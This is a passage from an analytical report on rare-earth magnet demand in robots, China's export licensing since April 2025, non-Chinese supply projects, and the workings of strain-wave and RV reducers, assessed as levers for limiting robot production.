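| All H, half saved | 14 g | 28–63 g |
| All SH, half saved | 21 g | 42–95 g |
| H and SH, nothing saved | 35 g | 70–158 g |
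| H and SH, 70% saved | 10.5 g | 21–47 g |
| Electric-car grades, after savings | 49 g | 98–219 g |

The 70 percent saving deserves less weight than the others because it is the top of a range in Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a newsletter article that relies on data from a patent-search company. Alden warns that a change of one magnet grade could move his heavy rare-earth figure by up to 50 percent either way. Since nobody outside the robot companies knows which grades they use, the true amount could plausibly be half his estimate or twice it.

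Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives a second estimate, from market participants, of 2 to 4 kilograms of magnet per humanoid, with more than 40 servo motors in each. They expect 890,000 humanoids to need around 3,200 tonnes of magnet in 2030, or 3.6 kilograms each, which is well within Alden's range. Their figure for current demand, under 35 tonnes, fits the 13,000 to 16,000 humanoids that analysts counted for 2025, at 2.2 to 2.7 kilograms each. It is too low for the 50,000 to 100,000 robots the participants expect in 2026, because it would leave each with less than a kilogram.

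The amount of magnet material in industrial arms is less certain. The metals-information firm SMM estimates in *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* that industrial robots used 16,783 tonnes of magnets in 2025. For roughly 600,000 installations, that is 28 kilograms per robot, or more than 4 kilograms for each of six motors, which is more than an electric car's motor typically contains. SMM may be counting more machines than the International Federation of Robotics does, or assuming too much magnet material in each, so its total is best treated as an upper limit. SMM expects magnet use to grow by 9 percent in 2026 while robot production grows by 15 percent, because manufacturers are slowly reducing the amount in each robot.

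### Ten million robots, or 21 million cars

Forecasts of humanoid production vary widely. Alden cites Goldman Sachs's base case of 1.4 million a year by 2035 and the Bank of America Institute's projection of 10 million. He compares robots with electric cars to see what these forecasts would mean for supply.

Carmakers sold 21 million electric cars in 2025, including plug-in hybrids. A third of the purely battery-powered cars had no NdFeB motor, while some of the others had two. Alden arrives at 19.4 million magnet motors. At 1.8 kilograms of magnet for a battery car's motor and 1.1 for a hybrid's, they contain 30.1 million kilograms, or 1.4 kilograms per car sold. These motors run hotter than a robot's and need EH or AH magnets. Even after savings, 4.25 to 5.5 percent of the magnet is heavy rare earth, counting terbium at 2.5 times its weight, compared with 1.75 percent in his robot. Dividing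 the cars' total by the 57 grams in a mid-range humanoid gives

$$\frac{30.1\times 10^{6}\ \text{kg} \times 0.04875}{0.057\ \text{kg}} \approx 26\ \text{million robots}.$$

The arithmetic is correct, but 26 million robots is the middle of a wide range. The estimate falls to 19 million if each robot has 4.5 kilograms of magnet and rises to 42 million if each has 2 kilograms. The dysprosium saving does not change the estimate if carmakers and robot makers save the same proportion.

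The IEA gives higher figures for cars, with 2 to 4 kilograms of magnet per motor and 8.5 to 11 percent heavy rare earths in high-performance magnets. Alden's percentages are exactly half of these, as they would be if the IEA's figures were for magnets made without the 50 percent saving. The IEA's figures can't describe the average car. Even at the low end of both ranges, 19.4 million motors would need about 3,300 tonnes of heavy rare earths, and Alden cites an IEA figure of 3,500 tonnes for the whole world's purchases of dysprosium and terbium in 2024. The IEA also estimates that electric-car motors account for 9 percent of demand for magnet rare earths. That is about 8,000 tonnes, close to the 9,000 tonnes Alden calculates for a year with higher car sales.

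The 2024 supply of heavy rare earths was equivalent to 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium, counting each tonne of terbium as 2.5 tonnes of dysprosium. Electric cars would use 31 percent of that supply at 2025 sales levels, and the 1.4 million robots in Goldman's forecast would use 1.7 percent. Ten million robots would use about 12 percent, with a range of 7 to 17 percent depending on the mass of the magnets in each robot. They would also need about 9,200 tonnes of light rare earths, or 11 percent of the 87,000 tonnes sold in 2024.

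Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* gives a higher estimate. The consultancy calculates that 10 billion humanoids would take 186 times the world's annual magnet production, so 10 million would take 19 percent of it, compared with Alden's 11 or 12 percent of the metals. Adamas may assume more magnet in each robot, and its production figure is probably older and smaller. By either estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would add a lot of demand but would not exhaust the supply. All the heavy rare earth sold in 2024 would be enough for about 83 million mid-range humanoids.

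By Alden's figures, 10 million robots would take a slightly larger share of the supply of heavy rare earths, which China dominates, than of light ones, which other countries also refine. Robots would therefore not make the heavy metals any less of a bottleneck. Alden concludes that a robot boom would shift demand from heavy to light rare earths. That is true relative to electric cars, whose magnets are much richer in heavy metals, but not of the market as a whole.

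How well a cap on magnet metals could limit robot production depends mostly on robots' current share of supply, which is tiny. The 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026 need about 46 tonnes of light rare earth, or 0.05 percent of supply. A general cap would be certain to limit humanoids only if it cut output by more than 99.9 percent. They also need less than three tonnes of heavy rare earth, about a third of a cubic metre of solid dysprosium, so a company could store several years' supply in a garage. If industrial arms use as much magnet as SMM estimates, they account for up to 6 percent of magnet rare earths, and a cap certain to limit them would still have to cut output by about 94 percent.

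Robot makers could also outbid many other customers. The US government guarantees one American producer at least $110 per kilogram for light rare earths, according to BOFIT. At that price, the 0.92 kilograms in a mid-range humanoid cost about $100. If the price rose tenfold, the robot would cost about $900 more, an increase of under 2 percent even for the cheapest machine in CSET's price range of $50,000 to $500,000. Carmakers could also pay much more, since the IEA estimates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add just 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. Makers of cheap appliances and loudspeakers would probably stop buying first, since they can switch to ferrite.

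Even without China, there would be enough rare-earth magnets for the robots now expected. The IEA's figures imply that magnet plants elsewhere can process about 5,600 tonnes of rare earths a year, enough for almost 6 million humanoids if robots took priority over every other use. The heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium would be scarcer than magnet-making capacity, because their separation outside China has barely begun.

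Old products also contain magnets. The IEA estimates that electrical and electronic waste holds about 50,000 tonnes of rare earths. That is as much as 50 million humanoids would need. Recyclers recover very little of it today because the magnets are small and scattered through many kinds of device. Motors from scrapped electric cars will be easier to process, and recyclers can sometimes turn old magnets straight back into powder for new ones. A cap on mining and refining would therefore not limit recycling, which is a growing source of supply.

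### Designing the magnets out

Ferrite is the most readily available substitute, but its field is a third as strong as that of NdFeB. A finished motor refitted with ferrite magnets would need about three times the current for the same torque, and its windings would produce ten times the heat. Designers therefore have to build a different motor, with a larger rotor and iron parts that concentrate the field. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor of equal torque weighs about 30 percent more. For a humanoid with 12 kilograms of motors, that would add 3.6 kilograms before any strengthening of the frame.

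The extra weight matters least near the trunk, because few other joints have to lift the motors in the waist, hips and shoulders. Those joints also have room for larger motors. A heavier wrist motor adds load to the elbow and shoulder whenever the arm moves, and a finger has no room for a larger motor. Alden thinks ferrite could probably serve most joints apart from small ones such as those in the hands. The IEA, however, describes ferrite as inefficient for compact motors. If Alden is right and the hands hold, say, 15 percent of a humanoid's magnet material, the robot could need only 0.3 to 0.7 kilograms of NdFeB.

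Robot makers may find it easier still to avoid only the heavy rare earths. NdFeB magnets with little or no dysprosium keep most of their strength, and the IEA places them between pilot and commercial production and lists robotics among their uses. They suit joints that stay cool, such as those in the neck and forearm, and could work in the legs if the designer added cooling or limited how long the robot carried heavy loads. After China restricted dysprosium and terbium in April 2025, some magnet makers began using gadolinium or holmium instead. China then added holmium to a second set of restrictions, which it has since suspended.

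Iron nitride magnets contain no rare earths and could in theory be almost as strong as NdFeB magnets, but they have only reached pilot production. The material tends to lose nitrogen when heated, and its durability is unproven. The American company Niron Magnetics has started building a factory for customers in the car and electronics industries. Robot joints cannot rely on iron nitride yet, and the obvious place to try it first would be in joints that stay cool and carry light loads.

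Some electric cars already use motors without permanent magnets, which create the rotor's field with electric current or use the pull between the windings and shaped iron. Alden considers these motors a poor fit for robot joints because a robot often has to hold an arm or leg still against gravity. While it does, a magnet-free motor continuously uses extra current to create its field, which drains the battery and heats the joint. This objection is weaker for industrial arms, which run on mains power and have brakes that can hold a joint still, and it hardly applies to the wheels of a warehouse robot. Magnet-free motors could therefore replace motors with NdFeB magnets in many non-humanoid robots, and their spread in cars would free magnets for humanoids.

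Many companies know how to make such motors. Gree has 280 patents on synchronous reluctance motors, one magnet-free type, while LG has 107 and Midea has 73, according to Evidence Engineering. These home-appliance makers developed the motors to save money on air-conditioner compressors. The article found no humanoid company with patents on magnet alternatives for its actuators. Patents are a poor guide to what a company could build in an emergency, but humanoid makers evidently haven't given the problem much attention while magnets remain available.

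The remaining option is to use a smaller magnet motor with more gearing. The elbow in the earlier example got 75 newton-metres from a 1 newton-metre motor and a 100:1 reducer. A quasi-direct drive with a 10:1 ratio and 95 percent efficiency would need a 7.9 newton-metre motor to produce the same torque. If magnet mass grew in proportion to motor torque, that motor would need about eight times as much magnet material.

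Actual humanoids differ much less. Alden attributes the low end of his range, 2 kilograms, to robots with high gear ratios and the high end, 4.5 kilograms, to quasi-direct drives. The difference is small partly because quasi-direct drives use wide, flat motors, whose magnets push at a greater distance from the axis and so produce more torque per kilogram. Higher gearing could work in almost any joint in the arms and trunk, but it makes legs worse at absorbing hard landings.

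Chinese companies tend to choose quasi-direct drives because they can get magnets cheaply and the design avoids expensive precision reducers, while Western companies tend to use strain-wave reducers. A robot with quasi-direct drives needs 2.5 kilograms more magnet, which contains less than $80 worth of light rare earth at the American guaranteed price. Few designers would add a set of precision reducers to save that amount, but they might if they couldn't get the magnets. Limiting only one of the two components would therefore increase demand for the other.

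It is uncertain how much these methods combined could reduce the need for rare earths. Japan redesigned many of its motors after China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, and its total demand for rare earths is now nearly 30 percent lower than it was then, which the IEA credits to government programmes and cooperation between companies. Part of the decline may have come from magnet production moving from Japan to China. Even if better design accounts for all of it, a 30 percent reduction over about 15 years is modest. But Japanese companies could buy Chinese rare earths again for most of that time, and a robot maker that couldn't get any magnets would accept heavier motors much sooner.

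### Magnets on the scorecard

Magnet supply is concentrated, which favors a cap, but nearly every other factor makes it hard for a cap on magnets to limit robot production. A general cap would damage the car industry long before it affected humanoids, so an agreement would have to ration magnets by use. This would work best at the finished-magnet stage, because magnet makers produce particular shapes and grades for particular motors and inspectors could check their order books, whereas oxides and metals are interchangeable commodities. Carmakers could still pass magnets on to robot makers, and anyone with the right tools can cut a large magnet into smaller ones.

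The EU will soon require some of the necessary records. From 2028, magnets above 0.2 kilograms will need a label and a digital record, and the rules explicitly name industrial robots, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. A humanoid's 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets, spread over 40 motors, comes to only 50 to 110 grams per motor, so regulators would have to count all the magnets in the robot together to reach the threshold.

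| Question | NdFeB magnets |
|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Separation is the easiest stage to watch, and China already tracks it; finished magnets are small and easy to hide |
| Can a holder keep it from others? | Leakage probably high: all humanoids projected for 2026 need under 3 tonnes of heavy rare earth |
| Does counting it limit the product? | Ratio of 2.25 among humanoids with NdFeB motors; much worse if some use ferrite |
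| How concentrated is supply? | By country: magnets 0.89, refining at least 0.71, mining about 0.4 |
| Is it necessary? | Hard to replace in hands; elsewhere ferrite motors about 30% heavier, or more gearing |
| Who else needs it? | Humanoids about 0.05% of light supply in 2026; industrial robots up to 6% |
| How soon can buyers replace it? | Probably over 36 months for all buyers outside China; much sooner for robot makers that outbid others or redesign |
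| Who holds it, and do they want restraint? | China, which also has nearly 60% of demand for magnet rare earths and the largest robot market |

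## China's rare-earth export controls as a trial of the lever

Since April 2025, Chinese companies have needed a licence from their government to export seven of the rare earths or magnets that contain them. These controls are the closest there has been to a real trial of limiting robot production through parts, although Beijing didn't intend them as one. China kept supplying its own factories, so the controls are a case of denying supplies to foreign buyers and can't show directly how an agreed limit would work. They do show how fast a licensing system takes effect and how customers respond.

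### The 2010 dispute with Japan

China had restricted rare earths in a political dispute once before. In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and China restricted shipments to Japan (Liu, 2026, *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*). Traders described a halt of about two months, but the Chinese government denied ordering one. Prices outside China rose roughly tenfold by the middle of 2011, partly because of the dispute and partly because China had cut its export quotas for all countries in the summer of 2010.

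High prices attracted investment. A Japanese state agency and a trading company lent the Australian miner Lynas $250 million, and the American company Molycorp spent heavily on reopening the Mountain Pass mine in California. Then customers learned to use less rare-earth material, Chinese supply returned and prices collapsed. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Lynas survived, partly because its Japanese lenders gave it more time to repay.

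The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's export quotas and duties. China replied that it was conserving a scarce resource. WTO rules accept that defence only if a country also restricts production or consumption at home. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China, finding that the quotas favoured Chinese industry over foreign buyers. China dropped the quotas the following year.

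Under this ruling, a country that limits robot parts would have a much better case if it rationed its own robot makers as strictly as foreign ones than if it rationed only exports. China's Ministry of Commerce now cites national security and non-proliferation instead, according to Global Times' *China’s Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026). Trade law gives governments far more freedom to act on those grounds.

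### What an exporter has to file

The licensing rules took effect on 4 April 2025, the day China announced them. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the seven elements as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with their oxides, alloys, compounds and magnet materials. Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list, so an NdFeB magnet needs a licence only if it contains one of the listed elements, usually dysprosium or terbium.

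The Chinese seller applies to the Ministry of Commerce for permission to export, but the foreign buyer has to supply much of the paperwork. An application includes the sales contract, a technical description of the goods and a certificate from the end user, the company that will use them. In the certificate, the end user states what the goods are for and promises not to change that use or pass them on without permission. Companies told the Financial Times in June 2025 that officials were also asking for production details and confidential customer lists.

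Such files can show roughly how many robots a company plans to make. An order for 30 tonnes of joint magnets, for example, is enough for about 7,000 humanoids if each uses 4.5 kilograms of magnets, or 15,000 if each uses 2 kilograms. The magnets' shapes and grades would narrow the range, because they show how many motors of each size the robot has. After a few years of applications, the ministry could know more about foreign humanoid production than any foreign government knows about Chinese production. Inspectors enforcing an agreed limit would want the same records for every country.

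The ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application, so decisions on the first ones, counting from 4 April, were due around the middle of June. Exports would therefore have slumped in the spring even if officials had eventually approved everything. Many applicants were still waiting at that point. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts makers, said in early June that its members had filed hundreds of applications and received approval for about a quarter.

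Officials have since varied how quickly they approve licences. Telegraph India's *China’s rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025) reports that magnet exporters faced closer scrutiny of their applications from September 2025. A year later, the consultancy Capital Economics thought China was testing the limits of its truce with Washington by approving licences more slowly, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The ministry says it approves every legitimate civilian application that meets the requirements. Both accounts may be true, since the ministry could approve a licence three months late, after a factory with two weeks of stock had already stopped production.

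Delaying licences also makes the control hard to contest. A government that refuses a licence has to give a reason, but an applicant who is kept waiting cannot easily prove that the official was told to delay.

### The October 2025 rules and their suspension

On 9 October 2025, China announced much wider controls. They added five elements and dozens of pieces of refining technology (Howe, 2025, *China's October rare earth exports rise 9% from September*).

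China also claimed authority over goods made abroad. The new rules would have required a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to sell a product in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The United States has long applied a similar rule to foreign products made with American chip technology.

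Whether such a rule would cover a robot depends on which rare earths officials count. The cheapest humanoid in CSET's price range costs $50,000, which puts the threshold at $50. A mid-range humanoid contains about 57 grams of heavy rare earths, which would be worth $50 only at a price of around $880 a kilogram. The light rare earths are worth about $100 at the price the US government guarantees, so if officials counted those as well, the rule would cover any such robot priced below $100,000. It would not cover a more expensive robot with the same magnets. A threshold based on value is therefore a poor way to cover robots, and one based on the mass of magnet in each machine would work better.

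Nobody learned whether China could enforce the rule. US President Donald Trump responded to the October rules by threatening a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on critical software. He met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and China suspended the rules for a year on 7 November. Clark Hill reports that the United States agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

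The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, China extended it to 10 January 2027, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. The tariff truce ends on the same date, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. In late November, the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond.

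None of this has changed the April rules. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that on 1 December 2026 exporters still needed case-by-case licences for dysprosium, terbium and the other five elements.

### Exports, prices and stopped factories

Chinese customs publishes monthly figures for magnet exports by country. The figures, given in tonnes in the table, cover all rare-earth magnets, including those that need no export licence.

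| Period | To all countries | To the United States | To Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier monthly average | About 4,800 (January–September 2024) | 586 (2022–2024) | |
| May 2025 | 1,238 | 46 | |
| August 2025 | 6,146 | About 590 | 256 |
| October 2025 | About 5,500 | 656 | |
| First half of 2026, monthly average | Record level | 479 | |
| August 2026 | About 5,000 | 512 | 212 |
| September 2026 | 6,165 | 604 | 172 |

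China's worldwide exports roughly halved in April 2025 and again in May, to about a quarter of the 2024 average. Exports to the United States fell by 92 percent. No plausible change in demand could explain such a fall in two months, and the timing leaves little doubt that the licences caused it.

Exports recovered almost as fast. Exports to all countries passed 5,500 tonnes in July, after China had reached deals with the European Union and the United States, and by August they were at a seven-month high. Telegraph India reports that exports over the first nine months of 2025 came to 39,817 tonnes, 7.5 percent less than a year before. The shortfall was about 3,200 tonnes, or 20 days of normal trade, which could be missed in the annual figures.

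Buyers regained 90 percent of their former supply in little over three months because China started issuing licences again. They had replaced hardly any of the Chinese supply, so this period is not the replacement time in the scorecard. The trial ended too early to show how foreign industry would cope with a year-long cut-off.

China's monthly magnet exports to the United States averaged 479 tonnes in the first half of 2026, about 20 percent below the level of 2022 to 2024, according to Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). But *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's exports to the whole world set a record over the same six months. A single month's figure can be misleading. UNN's *China's rare earth magnet exports to US hit nine-month high* reports a 56 percent jump between September and October 2025, and part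 of such a swing may only reflect a few large shipments leaving a week later.

Bloomberg's figures leave out magnets inside finished products, and a company that can't import a magnet may be able to import the whole motor. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that several carmakers were considering moving some production of parts to China for this reason. A robot maker could likewise buy complete actuators from a Chinese supplier, which would defeat the control on magnets and leave the company more dependent on China.

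Prices outside China quickly rose above those inside. Argus Media's European price for dysprosium tripled within a month of the April announcement, to about $850 a kilogram, and terbium rose from $965 to $3,000. Buyers with a licence still paid close to the Chinese price. For a humanoid with 57 grams of heavy rare earth, counted as dysprosium, the increase adds only about $30 to the metal's cost, so price alone would not have stopped anyone from building one.

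Later price figures are rougher. ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026) covers ores, metals and compounds but not magnets. From January to October 2026 the value of these exports rose by 46.4 percent while the tonnage fell by 8.7 percent, so the average price per kilogram rose by 60 percent. Some of that increase could come from a change in the mix of rare earths exported, since terbium is worth hundreds of times as much per kilogram as lanthanum. UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons* reports that yttrium oxide from outside China cost 60 percent more than the average from all sources.

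The best evidence of lost production comes from carmakers. Ford closed its Chicago Explorer factory for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, described supply as "hand to mouth" in an interview cited in Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars at about the same time, and CLEPA said that several European production lines had shut down. The stoppages lasted only days or weeks, and companies later made up some of the lost output.

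Other reports describe fears of disruption, particularly in the arms industry, where companies rarely disclose what they failed to build. These fears may be justified, but they can't be counted as lost production.

### Tesla's Optimus

At least one robot maker also said that the controls had affected it. On 22 April 2025, less than three weeks after licensing began, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the licensing requirement had affected Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, whose arms use permanent magnets. He said that China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use, and that Tesla was trying to get a licence.

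Tesla's robots required only tiny amounts of magnet. Musk expected the company to have thousands of robots working in its factories by the end of the year, and five thousand humanoids would need between 10 and 22.5 tonnes. Even in May, the worst month, the United States imported 46 tonnes of magnets from China. That was enough for at least 10,000 humanoids, more than half the number installed worldwide in all of 2025.

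Total supply was always large enough for Tesla, but the licence could still delay the company because it applied to a particular buyer and use. Tesla's motors need magnets of a certain shape and grade, and the magnets that reached other American companies that month were mostly for car parts and loudspeakers. A licensing official can delay a humanoid maker by not processing its application, whereas a general cap on magnet metals would have to stop almost all world output to be sure of the same effect.

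How much the licences delayed Optimus is uncertain. Tesla missed Musk's target by a wide margin. The Information, a technology news site, reported in October 2025 that Tesla had accumulated Optimus bodies without hands or forearms, and attributed this to the difficulty of engineering those parts. Hands and forearms contain many of the small motors for which magnets are hardest to replace, so a magnet shortage could have added to the problem. But Musk did not estimate how many robots the licences had prevented Tesla from building, and a company behind schedule has a reason to cite outside causes. The case is good evidence that licensing can affect a humanoid maker, but weak evidence that it reduced the number of humanoids built.

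### How China used the licences

The April rules apply to every country equally, but magnets have reached some countries much more easily than others. 최's *中 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축* reports that China exported 6,165 tonnes in September 2026, including 2,454 to the European Union, 604 to the United States and 172 to Japan. Exports to the EU and the United States had risen by about a fifth since August, while exports to Japan had fallen by a fifth.

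European companies can get licences faster through what officials call a "green channel". At trade talks in Beijing in early October, China promised to keep the channel open, and the two sides agreed to limit China's exports of hybrid cars to the EU for four years. *Glädjebesked för EU* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the channel will continue whether or not China and the United States extend their truce. China wants help with European export licences in return. *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry hopes Europe will help resolve "key individual cases" in which Chinese entities are seeking licences for European dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

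In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow a military response. On 6 January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had stopped reviewing licence applications from Japanese industry in general. Reuters could not confirm this in *China Curbs Rare Earth Exports to Japanese Companies after Dual-Use Ban* (2026), which quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that civilian users would not be affected.

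Trade figures from the following months make the ministry's assurance hard to believe. China's magnet exports to Japan fell 52 percent year on year in July 2026 and 17 percent in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Military buyers are unlikely to have accounted for half of Japan's imports. Japan's imports of raw dysprosium may have fallen further, as Global Times puts the drop at 82 percent for the first half of the year. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes the stalled goods as mainly related to defence, but many rare-earth products have both military and civilian customers.

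China also began restricting exports to specific companies. In June 2026 it barred all exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list for closer checks (闫, 2026, *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*). By October, Japan had reportedly asked the United States to press China over a possible shortage of yttrium. In reply, the Chinese foreign ministry defended the controls as lawful and did not offer to relax them (Global Times, 2026, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*).

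A limit on robots would need lists of named companies, because they let officials restrict robot makers without affecting car makers. China has used its lists, and its licences in general, for a different purpose. It has eased or tightened supply in disputes over tariffs, chip rules, hybrid cars and a remark about Taiwan. Even the opening of talks on AI came at a meeting where the two governments were discussing an extension of the trade truce.

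This history would make it harder for China to administer an agreed limit. If a shipment to a Japanese or American robot maker arrived late, the maker's government would suspect that China was using the delay to apply pressure over another issue. It would probably be right often enough for the suspicion to persist.

### New mines and magnet plants

Governments that depended on China responded by paying for their own supply. The United States made the largest commitment. In July 2025, its Department of Defense agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and became the company's largest shareholder. MP had begun making magnets at a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, and with government support it plans a second plant that would bring the company's total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. The second plant should start up in 2028, and the government has guaranteed buyers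 for all its output for ten years.

MP also received the guaranteed price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, likewise for ten years. If the market price is $p$ dollars and MP sells $q$ kilograms, the government pays

$$(110 - p)\,q \quad \text{whenever } p < 110.$$

At a market price of $70, for example, 5,000 tonnes a year would cost the government $200 million. The guarantee protects MP from what happened to Molycorp at the same mine. China can no longer drive the company out of business simply by relaxing its controls and letting prices fall, although doing so could make the guarantee expensive for the American government.

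Chinese supplies of heavy rare earths are harder to replace. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025 and its first terbium in June, becoming the first commercial producer of both outside China in many years. Its new equipment can process up to 1,500 tonnes a year of mixed material, of which dysprosium and terbium are only a small part. Even that small part could supply many robots, since a million mid-range humanoids need only 57 tonnes. MP is adding heavy rare-earth separation at Mountain Pass with help from a $150 million government loan.

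| Project | Product | Announced capacity, tonnes a year | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, Texas | Magnets | 10,000 in two plants | Second plant due in 2028 |
| Vulcan Elements, United States | Magnets | 10,000 | Government loan agreed in November 2025 |
| Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | Magnets | 2,000 at first | Opened in September 2025 |
| Vacuumschmelze, South Carolina | Magnets | 2,000 | Opened in late 2025 |
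| Lynas, Malaysia | Separated heavy rare earths | 1,500 of mixed feed | Producing since May 2025 |

The four magnet projects have a combined announced capacity of 24,000 tonnes a year. That is about a third of China's annual exports at the September 2026 rate, and far more than humanoid makers need. It would be enough for 5 to 12 million humanoids a year, at 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets each. But new magnet plants usually take years to reach full production and satisfy demanding customers, and most of these will sell first to carmakers and the armed forces.

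Companies are also buying mines. In October 2026, Lynas agreed to pay 968 million Australian dollars for Meteoric Resources, which is developing a clay deposit in Brazil. USA Rare Earth is merging with Serra Verde, which already mines a clay deposit there. Much of the world's supply of heavy rare earths comes from such clays. *Seltene Erden* (2026), an article for investors, mentions both deals.

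American law will soon give the new producers more customers. From 1 January 2027, the Pentagon may no longer buy rare-earth magnets whose materials come from China, even if another country did the later processing. An executive order of July 2026 also ends most of the waivers that contractors have used to avoid such rules, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026). This opinion article accuses arms companies of years of delay and argues that supply-chain studies and stockpiles give producers no lasting reason to invest, whereas a ban on Chinese magnets does. An industry association replies that approving a new source can take up to two years. Robot makers outside the arms industry need fewer approvals, so they could probably switch faster.

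Stockpiles are nevertheless growing. In February 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals with about $12 billion in public and private money. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies against stockpiling and were limiting the amounts they approved. Such limits help keep the lever working, but they work much better against carmakers than against humanoid makers, whose needs are so small that a few months of generous licences could cover several years.

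Analysts quoted by MiningMX still expect the alternatives to take years to make a real difference. If the plants open roughly on schedule, China could probably still interrupt magnet supplies to foreign robot makers in 2027, but a cut-off around 2030 would do much less harm. China's export controls brought that date forward by leading governments to fund many of these projects, which had been looking for money before April 2025.

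### China's own robot makers

The licences apply only to exports, so Chinese robot makers could keep buying dysprosium magnets, probably at lower prices than their foreign competitors. Most of the humanoids installed in 2025 were in China. World shipments of humanoids still nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, when the April rules were in force throughout.

The controls may have slowed the growth of Western robot production a little, but any slowdown was too small to see in the world total. They may also have moved some production to China instead of preventing it.

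Restricting the supply of mining chemicals could limit Chinese production. In November 2026, Thailand announced a ban on exporting these chemicals to the Myanmar mines that supply Chinese refiners, because the mines were polluting rivers that flow into northern Thailand. If Thailand enforces the ban and the miners can't get the chemicals elsewhere, China's own magnet makers will have less dysprosium and terbium. *Seltene Erden* cautions that the ban's scope and enforcement are unclear, and heavy rare-earth prices had not risen by the start of December.

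China could restrict the supply of rare earths to its own robot factories far more reliably than to foreign ones. It already sets mining quotas and tracks rare earths through its domestic industry, and since 2025 it has had officials who review end-user certificates. Requiring the same certificates from domestic robot factories as from foreign ones would be a small administrative step. China has shown no sign during the trial of wanting to take it, and every concession it has won with the licences depended on foreign buyers being short of materials that Chinese buyers could get.

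## Precision reducers, roller screws and the machines that make them

China dominates the supply of magnets for robot joints, but it still buys many of its best gears and screws from Japan and Europe. The Japanese companies Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco lead the markets for strain-wave reducers and RV reducers, respectively. Japan could therefore have some of the influence over these parts that China has over dysprosium. How long that would last depends on how fast Chinese makers catch up and whether robots need such gears.

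### How the gears and screws work

In a strain-wave reducer, each turn of the oval plug moves the flexible cup backwards by the difference between its number of teeth and that of the rigid ring around it. With $N_c$ teeth on the cup and $N_r$ on the ring, which stays still, the reduction ratio is

$$N = \frac{N_c}{N_r - N_c} = \frac{200}{202 - 200} = 100.$$

If the designer fixes the cup and lets the ring turn, the ratio is 202/2, or 101. The cup and ring must differ by at least two teeth because the oval has to mesh on both sides. A higher ratio therefore requires more teeth. On a cup 60 millimetres across, 200 teeth are less than a millimetre apart. A ratio of 320:1, near the top of what manufacturers sell, would take 640 teeth spaced 0.3 millimetres apart on the same cup.

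The RV reducer is a type of cycloidal reducer. A cycloidal reducer has a disc with rounded lobes along its edge, sitting inside a ring of steel pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than there are pins. An off-centre crank pushes it around the inside of the ring, and each turn of the crank moves the disc back by about one lobe. The RV design puts ordinary gears in front of this. A small gear on the motor shaft drives two or three larger ones, and each of these turns a crankshaft that helps push the disc. The crankshafts also carry the disc's slow rotation to the output. If the small gear has $Z_1$ teeth, the larger gears have $Z_2$ each and the ring has $P$ pins, the ratio is

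$$N = 1 + \frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\,P.$$

An RV reducer with a 12-tooth input gear, 36-tooth planet gears and 40 pins has a reduction ratio of 1 + (36/12) × 40 = 121. The 1 is added because the planet gears travel around the input gear as the output turns.

Many lobes press on the pins at once, so an RV reducer is stiff and survives shocks that could damage the thin cup of a strain-wave reducer. This difference affects where robot makers use each type. According to *On the potential of high ratio planetary gearboxes for next generation robots*, cycloidal gearboxes, which include RV reducers, are used in more than 75 percent of the joints in industrial robots, especially those near the base, and strain-wave reducers in about 20 percent, mostly nearer the hand.

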